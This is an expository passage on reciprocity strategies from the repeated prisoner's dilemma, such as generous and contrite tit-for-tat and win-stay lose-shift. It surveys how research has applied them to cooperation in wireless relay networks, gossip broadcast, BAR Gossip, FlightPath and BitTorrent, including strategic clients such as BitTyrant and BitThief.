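Contrite tit-for-tat, a well-known alternative to generosity, also takes the player's own last move into account. It tracks who is in good or bad standing, which lets it repair an implementation error with a single retaliation, but it fails after a perception error. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) follow such a case move by move in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* and find the same endless alternation as under tit-for-tat.

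Win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov, repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. It therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round. If A defects by mistake, A earns 5 and keeps defecting, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch, so cooperation resumes after one round of mutual defection. The same happens if B misreads A's move, so the rule corrects both mistaken moves and misread ones.

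But win-stay, lose-shift is weak against players who defect on purpose. Against a player who always defects, it switches every round and averages 0.5, while the defector averages 3. It is also barely stable. A player who defects once against it earns 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation, so with any discounting, defecting earns more. Boerlijst and colleagues give the general condition for stability as T + δP < R + δR. In the donation game this becomes δ > c/(b − c), which is possible only if the benefit b is more than twice the cost c.

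| Rule | After a wrong move | After a misread move | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Echo | Echo | Any noise |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | Two retaliations on average | Two retaliations on average | Lets some deliberate defections pass |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One retaliation | Echo | Players must agree on who is at fault |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | One round of mutual defection | Constant defectors exploit it |

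When Boerlijst and colleagues simulated evolving populations, contrite tit-for-tat or something close to it took over in 79 of 100 runs with T = 5.5 and in 71 of 100 with T = 3.5. The simulations contained only implementation errors, which contrition can handle. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) offers a deterministic rule that corrects errors and prevents repeated exploitation, but its players also always perceive their payoffs correctly. Boerlijst and colleagues do propose one rule, Prudent Pavlov, that is evolutionarily stable and immune to both implementation and perception errors.

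Contrition in its original form therefore suits radio networks poorly, where a node judges its neighbours by what it overhears. Most designers of these networks have used generosity instead.

### Relaying packets on a battery

In a wireless network without infrastructure, a device reaches distant ones through others that relay its packets. Relaying uses the relay's battery and brings it no direct benefit, so the relay is playing something like a donation game. *Cooperation in Wireless Ad Hoc Networks* (Srinivasan, Nuggehalli and colleagues, 2003) applied generous tit-for-tat to this problem. Its example is a student whose laptop joins networks in classrooms, the library and coffee shops, and whose battery has to last until the evening.

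In the model, each of N nodes has an energy budget ρ per time slot, equal to its battery charge divided by how long the battery should last. In every slot, a source and one or more relays are chosen at random, so a node's position in the network doesn't matter. Each relay tells the source whether it accepts, and one refusal blocks the session. In a successful session, the source and every relay each use one unit of energy.

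If all nodes have the same budget and every session needs one relay, the best common acceptance rate τ follows from the budget. A node is the source in one slot out of N and the relay in another, and it spends a unit each time the session goes ahead, so it uses 2τ/N per slot. Setting this equal to ρ gives

τ = Nρ/2

With 25 nodes and a budget of 0.03, nodes should accept 37.5 percent of requests. When budgets differ, the node with the smallest budget in a session determines the rate for that session, since a node with more energy gains nothing by being more helpful. In the simulated network, where budgets ranged from 0.01 to 0.03, the rate was 84 percent for sessions among only the nodes with the largest budgets and 12 percent for any session that included a node with the smallest budget.

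A node cannot simply accept requests at random at the rate τ, because a selfish node would then refuse every request and lose nothing. So each node tracks two running shares: ψ, the share of requests made to it that it has accepted, and φ, the share of its own requests that others have accepted. It refuses a request if

ψ > τ or φ < ψ − ε

and accepts otherwise. The first test protects its battery and the second is tit-for-tat, with ε as the generosity. A node keeps these shares for each type of session, with no record of individual neighbours, so a small device can run the rule in a network of any size.

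Srinivasan and colleagues proved that if all nodes follow the rule, their acceptance rates converge to the best common rate, and that no node can get a higher rate by abandoning the rule while the others follow it. They then simulated 25 nodes in five budget classes. With a positive ε, the rates converged as predicted. At ε = 0, the outcome depended on where the two shares started. At ε = −0.01, the rates fell to zero. A negative ε requires each node to receive slightly more help than it gives, but every accepted request is also one that some node relayed, so on average nodes receive exactly as much as they give. All of them therefore end up refusing requests.

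The generosity in this model allows for chance differences in which relays are asked to forward packets, and when. It does not address misread signals, because relays announce their refusals and no packets are lost or misheard.

Tolerating a gap of up to ε between the acceptance rate a node gives and the rate it receives can also let a free rider go unpunished. Suppose one node never relays in the network of 25 nodes with a common rate of 37.5 percent. Each of the others has one chance in 24 of drawing that node as its relay, so its own acceptance rate falls about 1.6 percentage points below what it gives. If ε is larger than that, nobody reacts. The free rider gets the full 37.5 percent for half the energy, and every other node loses about 4 percent of its throughput. With ε at 0.01 the others do react, and by the same arithmetic everybody's acceptance rate, including the free rider's, settles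 near 24 percent. One free rider causes a smaller gap in a bigger network, so ε has to shrink as the network grows.

The reaction also harms honest nodes. When Srinivasan and colleagues made one node in the second class and one in the fourth refuse all requests, the acceptance rates for those two types of session fell severely, but the others were unaffected. They take this as evidence that a selfish node has no motive to be a parasite. That holds if the owner cares about throughput, but an owner who mainly wants to save the battery might accept the loss, and the honest nodes of the same class would share it. The rule also requires each node to know the number of nodes in every class and their budgets, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave open how nodes would learn this.

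### Drops that never happened

A relay can accept a packet and then quietly drop it. The sender can catch this by listening for the relay's onward transmission. Suppose A sends a packet to B, which forwards it to C. If another device near A transmits at the same moment, A hears only a collision. C may have received the packet, but to A it looks as if B dropped it.

Milan, Jaramillo and Srikant (2012), in *Achieving Cooperation in Multihop Wireless Networks of Selfish Nodes*, first presented in 2006, modelled nodes that respond to apparent packet drops by dropping packets themselves. Collisions mistaken for deliberate drops can then drive throughput to zero even if all nodes are willing to cooperate.

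In a simplified example, two neighbours relay packets for each other, and collisions keep each from hearing a tenth of the packets the other forwards. Under strict tit-for-tat, each forwards the share of packets that it heard the other forward in the last round. Both start by forwarding everything and hear 90 percent. In the next round both forward 90 percent and hear 81. After seven rounds they forward less than half, and after 22 less than a tenth. The matching rule on a Wi-Fi channel drifts downward for a similar reason.

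A tolerance stops the decline if it is large enough. Let each node add an allowance g to the share that it heard, up to a maximum of 100 percent:

| Allowance g | Outcome when collisions hide 10% of forwarded packets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Forwarding falls towards zero |
| 5% | Forwarding settles at 50% |
| 9% | Forwarding settles at 90% |
| 10% | Both forward everything |
| 15% | Both can forward everything, but either can drop 5.6% unpunished |

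If the allowance is slightly smaller than the share that collisions hide, the system still runs, but at a fraction of its full rate equal to the allowance divided by that share. If the allowance is half that share, traffic falls by half.

Milan and colleagues used game theory to analyse generous tit-for-tat in regular networks with uniform random traffic. They found that its equilibrium is cooperative at any load the network can carry, provided that the nodes are far-sighted enough or, equivalently, that a delivered packet is worth enough relative to the resources used to send it. Two harsher schemes, one-step trigger and grim trigger, can sustain cooperation under milder conditions, which fits the general pattern that nodes need less patience to cooperate when the threatened punishment is heavier. The assumption of a regular network matters because nodes in real networks seldom have such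 similar neighbours and collisions.

### Shirking inside the tolerance

A selfish node that knows the allowance has no reason to forward every packet. If the allowance is 15 percent and collisions hide 10 percent of packets, the node can drop about 5.6 percent and its neighbours will still treat it as fully cooperative. When the network is quieter and collisions hide only 2 percent, the same allowance lets it drop about 13 percent without consequences.

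If every node does this, the losses multiply along the route. Over five relays that each drop 13 percent, only about half of the packets arrive, even though every node stays within the allowance. Unless nodes can measure the collision rate and adjust the allowance as they go, the designer has to set it high enough for the busiest hour, which permits unnecessary drops at all other times. Measuring the rate is hard because a forward hidden by a collision and a real drop look the same to the listener.

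In 2007, Jaramillo and Srikant designed DARWIN (Distributed and Adaptive Reputation mechanism for Wireless ad-hoc Networks), a protocol based on contrite tit-for-tat that relies less on an allowance for misread signals. A node punishes a neighbour only to the extent that the neighbour's record is worse than its own. Contrition normally breaks down after a misread move because the player who made the move does not know it was misread. In DARWIN, nodes tell their neighbours how much forwarding they have heard, so a node that seems to have dropped packets learns of it and can accept the punishment without retaliating.

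Jaramillo and Srikant prove, for a simple network model, that DARWIN is robust to imperfect measurements, resists collusion and can reach full cooperation. Contrition based on reports needs those reports to be honest, because a node could falsely accuse a neighbour, drop that neighbour's packets and present this as justified punishment.

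## Whether the victim or the whole group should punish

When a relay drops packets, the affected node can retaliate on its own. Game theorists call this direct reciprocity, and tit-for-tat is the standard example. Under indirect reciprocity, third parties who learn of a deviation punish too. Direct reciprocity needs no reports about other players, so false reports can't undermine it. But it deters only a player who depends on the victim, and in some networks no node depends much on any single neighbour.

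### Gossip broadcast

Gossip broadcast, also called epidemic broadcast, spreads messages such as pieces of a live video through a large network without a server that sends to everybody. The source gives each message to a few nodes. A node that receives a message for the first time passes it on to each neighbour with some probability, and they do the same. Many copies reach nodes that already have the message, but this redundancy keeps delivery going when nodes crash or leave.

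Suppose a node has 44 neighbours that all have a message, and each forwards it with probability 0.1. The node misses the message if none of them forwards it, which happens about 0.97 percent of the time. If one neighbour stops forwarding, this rises to 1.08 percent, whether that neighbour has crashed or is punishing the node.

Vilaça and Rodrigues (2013), in *On the Effectiveness of Punishments in a Repeated Epidemic Dissemination Game*, worked out what this does to incentives. In their model a node's payoff per message is

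u = (1 − q)(β − γp̄)

where q is the chance of missing the message, β the value of receiving it, γ the cost of forwarding one copy, and p̄ the expected number of copies that the node sends on. In the example p̄ is 4.4. A round covers a whole sequence of messages. At its end, nodes learn who forwarded with less than the agreed probability, and the punishers send the deviator nothing for the next k rounds.

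Because a designer cannot choose β or γ, Vilaça and Rodrigues judge a punishment by the range of ratios β/γ for which it can make cooperation a subgame-perfect equilibrium when nodes are patient enough. No punishment works unless β/γ is above p̄, because otherwise the messages are worth less than the cost of forwarding them.

### When only the victim punishes

A node that drops one neighbour saves p copies per message, where p is the forwarding probability. The neighbour retaliates by sending nothing back. Its copies mattered only when all the other neighbours had failed to deliver, which happens with a small probability q′, so the node misses an extra pq′ messages for every message sent. The loss, pq′β, outweighs the saving, pγ, only if β/γ is above 1/q′.

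When p is small, losing one neighbour hardly changes the chance of a miss, and the bound becomes about 1/q. A network that delivers 99 percent of messages needs a β/γ above 100, and one that delivers 99.9 percent needs one above 1,000. Longer punishments don't remove this requirement, because the deviator also avoids sending copies to the other node for as long as the two stop exchanging messages.

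The bound is less severe in a network that gets its reliability from a few neighbours who forward nearly everything. The next table assumes that a node's neighbours always have the message, that punishments are permanent and that nodes are very patient:

| Neighbours and forwarding probability | Messages missed | β/γ needed if only the victim punishes | β/γ needed if all neighbours punish |
|---|---|---|---|
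| 2 at 0.9 | 1% | 11 | 1.8 |
| 44 at 0.1 | 1% | 96 | 4.4 |
| 3 at 0.9 | 0.1% | 102 | 2.7 |
| 66 at 0.1 | 0.1% | 948 | 6.6 |

If a message is worth 20 times the cost of a copy, punishment by all neighbours works in every row, but punishment by the victim works only in the first. Vilaça and Rodrigues note that the unfavourable case arises easily, for instance when nodes have more neighbours than they need.

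### When all neighbours punish

A node that receives nothing from anybody has a payoff of zero, however reliable the network is. Since every deviation now brings the same total cut-off, a deviator does best to stop forwarding to everyone at once. It saves (1 − q)γp̄ in that round and then loses (1 − q)(β − γp̄) in each of k rounds. The factor 1 − q appears in both amounts and cancels, and for patient nodes the condition becomes

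β/γ > p̄(1 + 1/k)

With permanent punishment, this is the lowest ratio that any punishment could achieve. One round of punishment requires twice that ratio, and ten rounds require a ratio 10% above it. The formula assumes that reliability stays high during punishment. If it falls a lot and recovers afterward, the 1/k term grows by a constant factor.

In the model, a node that forwards slightly too little gets the same punishment as one that forwards nothing, so a node never benefits from partial shirking. Real neighbours have to estimate the forwarding probability by counting messages, so they can mistake an honest node for a deviator, as in the Wi-Fi throughput tests. Vilaça and Rodrigues assume that each round has enough messages to make such errors rare.

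### News that arrives late or not at all

All neighbours can punish a deviation only if they all hear of it. The victim has to send out an accusation, and the accused node may refuse to pass it on, so the accusation must travel by paths that avoid that node.

Some networks have no such paths, or none that help. In a tree, where each node receives everything from one node above it, the nodes below cannot punish a node that stops sending to them, because they send it nothing. A ring in which messages travel one way has the same problem. If A receives messages from the source and passes them to B, B to C and C back to A, then C can refuse to send to A, but A loses nothing because everything C has came through A.

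Adding paths from the source fixes this, but the deviator can still get messages from any neighbour that has not heard the accusation. Suppose ten neighbours each independently forward half of all messages, so that the deviator receives 99.9 percent. If five stop, it still receives 97 percent, and if nine stop, it receives half. Vilaça and Rodrigues prove that when even one neighbour is out of reach of the accusation, the range of β/γ that sustains cooperation shrinks to nothing as forwarding probabilities approach 1. They add that punishment by a majority might be enough in many realistic networks, but their limit result does not address this.

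Delays cause similar trouble. Suppose three neighbours hear of a deviation immediately, after two rounds and after four rounds, and each punishes for two rounds from then on. Their punishments never overlap, so in every round two of the three still supply the deviator. The neighbours can fix this by all stopping in the same round, so that those who heard first punish longest. Vilaça and Rodrigues show that the ratio needed is within a constant factor of the best possible if the period in which everybody punishes is longer than the slowest accusation takes to arrive.

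Nodes also need to be more patient when accusations spread slowly. In the worst case, the deviator receives everything and sends nothing until the last neighbour has heard. With permanent punishment and a detection lag of m rounds, the general test then becomes δᵐ ≥ γp̄/β. If p̄ is 4.4 and a message is worth 20 copies, δ must be at least 0.22 for a lag of one round, 0.74 for five rounds and 0.93 for twenty. Vilaça and Rodrigues recommend keeping delays short rather than compensating with longer punishments, which do more harm to wrongly accused honest nodes.

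### Accusations as moves in the game

These results assume that nodes pass on accusations faithfully. The 2013 analysis presents this as a simplification, defensible if accusations take few resources to send and punishing one node hardly affects the others. The second condition often fails, because a punished node that receives nothing has nothing to forward, and its neighbours lose a supplier. In the network with three neighbours that each deliver a message with probability 0.9, losing one raises the share of missed messages from 0.1 to 1 percent. A neighbour that still receives from the deviator would therefore do better not to pass on the accusation.

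*On the Range of Equilibria Utilities of a Repeated Epidemic Dissemination Game* (Vilaça and Rodrigues, 2015) addresses this problem in a network where all nodes can reach each other and each forwards a new message to f others chosen at random. The source also acts as a trusted mediator that collects accusations directly, so no node can block them. Every node sends the mediator a message of the same size whether or not it has an accusation to make, so withholding one saves nothing.

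The main device is to keep sending messages to the punished node but encrypt them with a key that every node except that one has. The punished node must keep forwarding messages it cannot read, and if it stops, the punishment continues for another round. The other nodes therefore receive exactly as much as before, so none of them has a reason to shield a deviator.

The mediator also checks forwarding. It gives each node a secret seed for a random-number generator that determines where the node must send each message, then asks the other nodes about random stretches of the stream. The longer the stream, the smaller the share it has to check. Vilaça and Rodrigues prove that for any f this gives a sequential equilibrium, the counterpart of subgame perfection for players who have seen different things. The result requires patient nodes, a long stream, and β/γ above a constant times f. With some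 optimisation the constant is at most 3. Direct reciprocity has no such limit when f is large.

A selfish node gains nothing from a false accusation, because nobody's deliveries change and its own reports don't affect whether the mediator punishes it. But it loses nothing either, and the mediator needs only one accuser to punish a node. A participant that enjoyed causing damage could therefore keep every other node from reading the stream, round after round. The model assumes that there are no such participants and no collusion. The second assumption matters because colluding nodes could vouch for copies that never arrived. The mediator is also a central authority, which tit-for-tat was supposed to make unnecessary, although it only supervises.

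### Trading message for message

Gossip weakens direct punishment because copies of a message arrive whether or not the receiver has done anything for the sender. If a node must give a message for each one it receives, it gains nothing from having many suppliers, since each of them requires a message in return. *BAR Gossip* (Li, Clement and colleagues, 2006) describes a live-streaming system built on this principle. BAR stands for the three kinds of participant the system allows for: Byzantine (arbitrary or malicious), altruistic (obedient to the protocol) and rational (selfish).

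The broadcaster sends each piece of the stream, called an update, to a few random clients. In every round each client then contacts one partner, and they trade in four steps:

1. The client's signature on the round number determines the partner. Nobody else can predict the choice, but the partner can verify it, so a client cannot shop around for extra trades.
2. Each side tells the other which updates it holds. The first to speak commits itself with a hash, a short fingerprint of its list, before it sees the other's list, so neither can tailor its answer.
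3. They exchange equal numbers of updates in encrypted form.
4. They exchange the keys.

By the time a client could cheat, it has already uploaded most of the data and has only a short message with the key left to send. If it withholds the key, its partner keeps asking, up to a fixed number of times, and receiving these requests takes more resources than answering the first one. The threat is small, but the client also has little to gain by withholding the key.

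Li and colleagues designed trades to need no memory of earlier ones because gossip partners change every round, so two clients have little chance to build up goodwill. They also wanted to avoid reputations that a malicious node could earn by good behaviour and then exploit.

The system does keep a group punishment in reserve, based on evidence instead of testimony. Clients sign what they send, so a client that promises certain updates and delivers rubbish has signed two contradictory statements. The partner can give these to an auditor, and the broadcaster then expels the offender permanently. An accuser cannot forge the signatures. Audit replies are all the same size, so a client saves nothing by covering for someone else. The scheme again requires a trusted party, since the auditor holds every client's private key.

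Under strictly equal trade, a client that has fallen behind has little to offer and so falls further behind. Li and colleagues added a second kind of exchange for such clients. A client offers recent updates and asks for old ones that it still lacks, and a partner that cannot supply enough of them makes up the difference with junk data. Junk packets are larger than real ones, so a partner never saves bandwidth by sending junk.

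They could not prove that selfish clients would take part in this exchange, so they tested alternative strategies on a prototype with 45 machines. A client that followed the protocol had at least one late update in 0.5 percent of rounds, compared with 48 percent for a client that skipped the second exchange. A client that took part but sent junk whenever it could did about as well as an obedient one, but uploaded 317 kilobits per second instead of 300.

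In simulations with 250 clients, ordinary gossip broke down once more than half of the clients took updates without passing any on. A single obedient client in a network of free riders received only the updates the broadcaster sent it directly, about one in ten. Under BAR Gossip, it still received nearly all of them. Collusion did more harm to BAR Gossip than free riding did. When half of the clients shared updates freely among themselves and traded little with outsiders, the outsiders received 93 percent of updates, too few for a watchable stream.

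Malicious clients also exploited a gap by claiming to hold exactly what their partner lacked, letting the partner upload its data and then going silent, which left no signed contradiction. When a fifth of clients did this, the rest still received over 93 percent of updates. The equilibrium proof also covers only clients that try to get the most out of each trade, without planning across several trades.

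### Allowing a little imbalance

The same group, Li, Clement and colleagues, relaxed the strict balance in a later system, *FlightPath*. They criticise the earlier design for sending junk, fixing the audience in advance and leaving clients no room to adapt. In FlightPath, each peer keeps a running account with every partner and allows an imbalance of up to 10 percent. This is a form of generous tit-for-tat, and it brings back a modest amount of memory of past exchanges.

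A peer can then gain by cheating, but only slightly. To get x updates, it must upload at least x/1.1, so it can save at most about 9 percent of its uploads. It can hardly improve its picture either, because nearly every peer already has a clean one. The designers therefore call the protocol a 1/10-Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain more than a tenth by deviating. They limit the total gain from cheating over a whole session and do not try to make every step worth following.

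The extra freedom made a large practical difference. In tests with 517 peers on a 200-kilobit stream, 98 percent of peers received every packet of an hour-long video, and none missed more than six seconds. The stream also survived 70 percent of the peers suddenly leaving. When 10 percent of peers attacked the system by tying up as many trades as they could, no other peer's video suffered, but at 12 percent some did.

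The idea that a gain of up to 10 percent is too small to tempt anyone is an assumption about people. The designers argue that writing or installing a modified client takes effort and risks bugs or malware. But only one person has to write the client. The designers mention KaZaA Lite, a hacked version of a file-sharing program, which exaggerated its users' contributions to get them better service. With a gain of 9 percent on upload alone, there may be little demand for such a program, at least among people whose upload capacity costs them nothing extra.

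Message-for-message trade also requires both sides to want something from each other at the same moment. Video viewers usually do, because each holds a different part of the same stream. Vilaça and Rodrigues point out that in some efficient gossip protocols, nodes forward messages to others that have nothing to give back, so these protocols can rely only on monitoring and later punishment.

### Relays that need nothing in return

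Packet forwarding in a multihop wireless network is lopsided in this way. A node in the middle relays for many others, some of which may never be in a position to relay for it. In *Nash Equilibria of Packet Forwarding Strategies in Wireless Ad Hoc Networks*, Félegyházi, Hubaux and Buttyán studied how often this rules out cooperation.

In one model, routes are fixed and each node forwards the same share of everybody's traffic. A source can measure only the share of its own packets that got through, and cannot tell which relay dropped the rest. In each round, a node playing tit-for-tat sets its forwarding rate to the share of its own packets that got through in the previous round. So it punishes everyone it relays for, whether or not they had any part in the loss.

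Such a punishment reaches the offender only indirectly. If A drops S's packets, S forwards less for others. One of them, say T, then forwards less too, and if A sends its packets through T, fewer of them eventually get through. Félegyházi and colleagues call this chain a dependency loop. They prove that a relay does best to forward nothing if it has no such loop, or if every loop it has contains a node that does not react to how its own traffic fares.

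For a relay to do best by forwarding everything, three conditions together are enough:

1. For every source the relay serves, some loop leads from the relay through that source and back.
2. The relay's own traffic is worth enough to it, compared with the cost of forwarding.
3. All other relays play tit-for-tat.

The second condition is easiest to read when all sources send equal amounts and each delivered packet is worth b and costs c to forward. If the relay serves r routes and each loop has m + 1 links, it becomes

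b/c > r/δᵐ

Two nodes that relay only for each other have r = 1 and m = 1, so the condition reduces to δ > c/b, the same threshold as in the donation game. For a relay on three routes with five-link loops to keep forwarding at δ = 0.9, a packet must be worth about 4.6 times its forwarding cost. Each link in the loop adds a round of delay before the punishment arrives.

Félegyházi and colleagues tested how often the first condition holds by placing nodes and choosing destinations at random, then routing packets along the shortest paths. They assumed the second condition held. None of the 1,000 networks they generated met the first condition for every relay, because a single source that relays for nobody breaks the condition for every node on its route.

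Even the much weaker requirement that each relay have at least one loop was commonly met only when every node sent traffic along many routes, and it was met less often as networks grew. A few relays without loops can also set off an avalanche. When they stop forwarding, the sources that depend on them have no reason to forward for others, and the effect spreads. Félegyházi and colleagues traced this step by step and found that it usually stops. When each node had many routes, the avalanche did not reach most relays. Those relays could still cooperate, although the analysis does not show that they would.

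Srinivasan and colleagues reached a more hopeful result because they drew sources and relays at random, so every node depended equally on all the others over time. Félegyházi and colleagues expect that moving nodes would also depend on each other more, but they studied only networks with stationary nodes.

They conclude that most static networks need some added incentive. One proposal is a virtual currency that a node earns by relaying for any other node and spends on sending its own packets, so a relay no longer has to depend on the source it serves. The other is to share reports of each node's behavior and refuse service to nodes with bad records. Private file-sharing communities keep such records on their members. These records are useless unless the network can identify the node each one belongs to, whereas a tit-for-tat relay needs to know only how its own packets fared.

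## File sharing: paying back the peers who upload

People downloading the same file at the same time can trade more easily than relays in a wireless network, because each soon has parts that the others lack. BitTorrent, which Bram Cohen described in a 2003 paper, relies on such trades. It divides a file into pieces, and the peers that want the file form a group called a swarm. A server called the tracker gives each newcomer the addresses of a random selection of peers in the swarm. Peers that have the whole file and keep uploading it are called seeds.

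### Ranking the uploaders

Each client decides for itself whom to serve, and it repeats the decision every 10 seconds:

1. It ranks the peers that want data from it by how fast each has recently sent data to it.
2. It uploads to the few at the top of the ranking and refuses the rest.
3. It also uploads to one or two peers picked at random, whatever they have sent, and replaces them every 30 seconds.
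4. It divides its upload capacity equally among all the peers it serves.

The random slots let in newcomers, which have no pieces to trade yet. They also let a client find out whether a peer it has never dealt with would be a better partner than its current ones. *On the Robustness of BitTorrent Swarms to Greedy Peers*, by Carra, Neglia and colleagues, gives the usual numbers for older software as four regular slots and one random slot. Later versions of the official client have two random slots, and the number of regular slots grows with the square root of upload capacity. With the settings listed in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, 2007), a client with 100 KB/s of upload capacity has seven slots of about 14 KB/s each, and one with 6,400 KB/s has 61 slots of about 105 KB/s each.

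Most descriptions call this rule tit-for-tat, but tit-for-tat would return to each peer what it had sent. Suppose a client can upload 100 KB/s and has four regular slots and one random slot, so that each slot gets 20 KB/s. Five peers send it data:

| Peer | Sends to the client (KB/s) | Gets back (KB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 |
| B | 24 | 20 |
| C | 16 | 20 |
| D | 12 | 20 |
| E | 8 | 0, unless it draws the random slot |

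Peer A gets no more than peer D. It could cut its upload from 40 to 9 KB/s and still get 20 KB/s, because it would stay ahead of peer E. The detection lag is short, since a peer that stops uploading can lose its slot within 10 or 20 seconds. But a peer is punished only if it drops out of the top four, so it can upload less without penalty as long as it keeps its place.

Cohen weakened the rule on purpose. *BitTorrent is an Auction* (Levin, LaCurts and colleagues, 2008) reports that he had found strict tit-for-tat slowed downloads too much.

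### The price of a slot

Piatek and colleagues studied how much a peer must upload to get a slot. In April 2006 their measuring client joined many swarms, waited for each peer to give it a random slot, and estimated the peer's capacity from the data that arrived. It recorded 301,595 addresses in 160 countries over 48 hours. They then used the estimated capacities in a model of the official client.

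The core of the model is a short calculation. Suppose a peer sends data to Q at a rate that beats a share S of the swarm, and Q has k regular partners drawn at random. Q refuses the peer only if all k partners send faster, so the peer gets a slot with probability

1 − (1 − S)ᵏ

With five partners, this is 41 percent for a peer that uploads faster than a tenth of the swarm, 83 percent for one faster than three tenths and 97 percent for one faster than half. A modest upload rate is therefore nearly as good as a very high one.

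At the measured speeds, a peer is practically certain to get a slot from a partner if it uploads to that partner at about 14 KB/s. A peer that gives each partner 100 KB/s could cut this to 15 KB/s and reduce its chance of a slot by only about 1 percent. Cutting further to 10 KB/s would reduce its chance by roughly 40 percent. Very slow peers almost never win a regular slot, so they too could upload less without losing anything, and the random slots still bring them more data than they send.

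Only 2 percent of the peers in the sample ran the official client that the model describes. Most ran Azureus, BitComet or µTorrent. The popular clients that Piatek and colleagues inspected divided their capacity among fewer slots than the official client did, and so wasted more per slot. The model therefore probably understates how much peers give away. Their measurements are consistent with this. Peers that gave the measuring client about 250 KB/s were downloading at only about 150 KB/s, whereas the model had predicted more than 200.

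Fast peers find one another slowly, which adds to the waste. A client learns a new peer's speed only when one of them gives the other a random slot. With two random slots each, this happens about every 7.5 seconds. By the formula in Carra and colleagues, a peer of median speed that wants five partners at least as fast as itself needs about ten such meetings, or 75 seconds. A peer in the fastest 1 percent that wants fifty such partners needs about 5,000 meetings, or more than ten hours. Most downloads end long before that, and in the meantime the fast peer uploads to slower ones.

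An earlier analysis by Qiu and Srikant found that, for some distributions of capacity, BitTorrent settles into a Nash equilibrium in which every peer uploads at full capacity. Piatek and colleagues concluded that real swarms, with typical file sizes and peers that come and go, don't reach this equilibrium.

### BitTyrant

Piatek and colleagues then modified Azureus into BitTyrant, a client that looks for the cheapest slots. For each peer it keeps two estimates: u, the upload rate that wins a slot there, and d, the download rate that the slot brings. Every 10 seconds it goes through these steps:

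1. It ranks all peers by d/u, the download it gets per unit of upload.
2. It serves them in that order, giving each one its u, until its upload capacity runs out.
3. If a peer has returned data for three rounds, it lowers its offer to that peer by 10 percent.
4. If a peer took the data and returned nothing, it raises the offer by 20 percent.

Suppose a client must upload at 10 KB/s to get the last of a peer's upload slots, and BitTyrant starts at 15. After every three successful rounds it lowers its rate, to 13.5, 12.2, 10.9 and then 9.8, when the peer stops uploading to it. BitTyrant raises its rate to 11.8 and starts lowering it again. From then on it uploads at between 10 and 12 KB/s in successful rounds and is refused in about one round in seven. At 11 KB/s per slot, a client with 128 KB/s of upload capacity can hold eleven slots. With the older fixed settings, it would send about 26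 KB/s to each of five peers.

The live test covered 114 popular swarms, most of them with 300 to 800 peers. In each, a BitTyrant client and an ordinary Azureus client started together, both with an upload limit of 128 KB/s. BitTyrant downloaded 1.72 times as fast in the median swarm and at least twice as fast in a quarter of them. In 12 swarms the two clients differed by less than 10 percent. Piatek and colleagues suspect that these swarms were short of pieces, since a strategic client can't download faster than the seeds release new data. They published the results in April 2007, and the figures apply to the software of that period.

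BitTyrant also asks the tracker for as many addresses as possible. Carra and colleagues, who presented their first results in 2008, argue that this mattered more than the bidding. They simulated 350 peers sharing a 50-megabyte file. When the other peers ran the older client with five slots, a single BitTyrant client gained, especially on a fast connection. It did worse when they limited it to 80 neighbours.

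BitTyrant's gain disappeared when the other peers ran the newer official client. With that client, fast peers spread their capacity over so many slots that no single slot returns much data for the upload needed to win it. BitTyrant's bidding also worked badly in the simulation, where a partner would periodically stop sending data for three rounds and BitTyrant then had to win the slot again. Although it was designed to exploit other peers, BitTyrant on a fast connection initially uploaded up to 25 times as many pieces as the official client would have, because it served so many peers at once.

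### When every client is strategic

Piatek and colleagues also ran a swarm of 350 machines on PlanetLab, a worldwide research network, with capacities and file size scaled down to a tenth. Downloads were faster when every machine used BitTyrant and still gave away its spare capacity than when they used Azureus, because fast peers filled their slots sooner.

The result reversed when the fast peers limited their upload to 100 KB/s, beyond which extra uploading brought them almost nothing:

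| Peer | Download time, fast peers give everything | Download time, fast peers keep the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Low capacity | 314 seconds | 733 seconds |
| 100 KB/s | 108 seconds | 190 seconds |

This is close to a prisoner's dilemma. Piatek and colleagues report that a peer gains by using BitTyrant whatever the others use, and that a fast peer loses almost nothing by withholding its surplus, yet the swarm slows down for everyone if the fast peers do this. BitTorrent's rule cannot deter them because it gives them nothing for the surplus. Newcomers also suffer because BitTyrant has no random slots for them, so they must rely on whatever capacity other peers have left over.

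Experiments that varied the share of peers using BitTyrant produced conflicting results. Levin and colleagues mixed BitTyrant and ordinary clients on about 110 PlanetLab machines. BitTyrant users did best when there were few of them, and their lead shrank as more peers competed for the last places, which took the least uploading to win. A swarm of only BitTyrant clients was still faster than one of only ordinary clients. Carra and colleagues found that switching from the newer official client to BitTyrant never helped a user, whatever share of users had switched. The average download got slower as BitTyrant spread, and a swarm of only BitTyrant clients was much slower than one of only official clients.

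Two differences in the set-ups probably explain this. Carra and colleagues left out a BitTyrant feature that they doubted would work, in which clients that recognise one another stop bidding and trade block for block, raising their rates until one of them reaches its capacity. They also compared BitTyrant with the newer official client, which is faster than the old one.

BitTorrent succeeded even though peers could cheat the rule. Piatek and colleagues attribute most of its speed to a small minority of fast peers who give more than they get, and think it works because most people run the software unmodified. Hales and Patarin had offered another explanation in 2005, that swarms with many generous peers outlast selfish swarms, so even releasing a selfish client might do little harm.

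### Uploading nothing at all

BitThief, which Locher and three co-authors presented in 2006, downloads without uploading anything. Instead of competing for regular slots, it contacts the tracker repeatedly to collect neighbours and downloads through their random slots. If every peer gives two random slots and has 80 neighbours, a free rider with 80 neighbours can expect two slots, and one with 400 can expect ten. At 14 KB/s a slot, ten slots provide 140 KB/s.

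Some clients made free riding harder. Azureus, for example, gave random slots less often to peers that had taken more than they gave. But a free rider could erase its record by reconnecting under a new identifier, unless the client remembered network addresses. *Building Better Incentives for Robustness in BitTorrent* reported in 2011 that users could easily set most clients to leech only, and cited research suggesting that this worked despite the incentives.

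Abolishing the random slots would remove this opportunity for free riders. Jun and Ahamad proposed doing so in 2005. Under their rule, a client keeps uploading to a peer until the blocks it has sent exceed the blocks it has received back by more than k. Free riders did worse under this rule, but the average download took longer, as Levin and colleagues report. Choosing whether to keep the random slots is like choosing whether to forgive in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that free uploads also keep the system open to newcomers.

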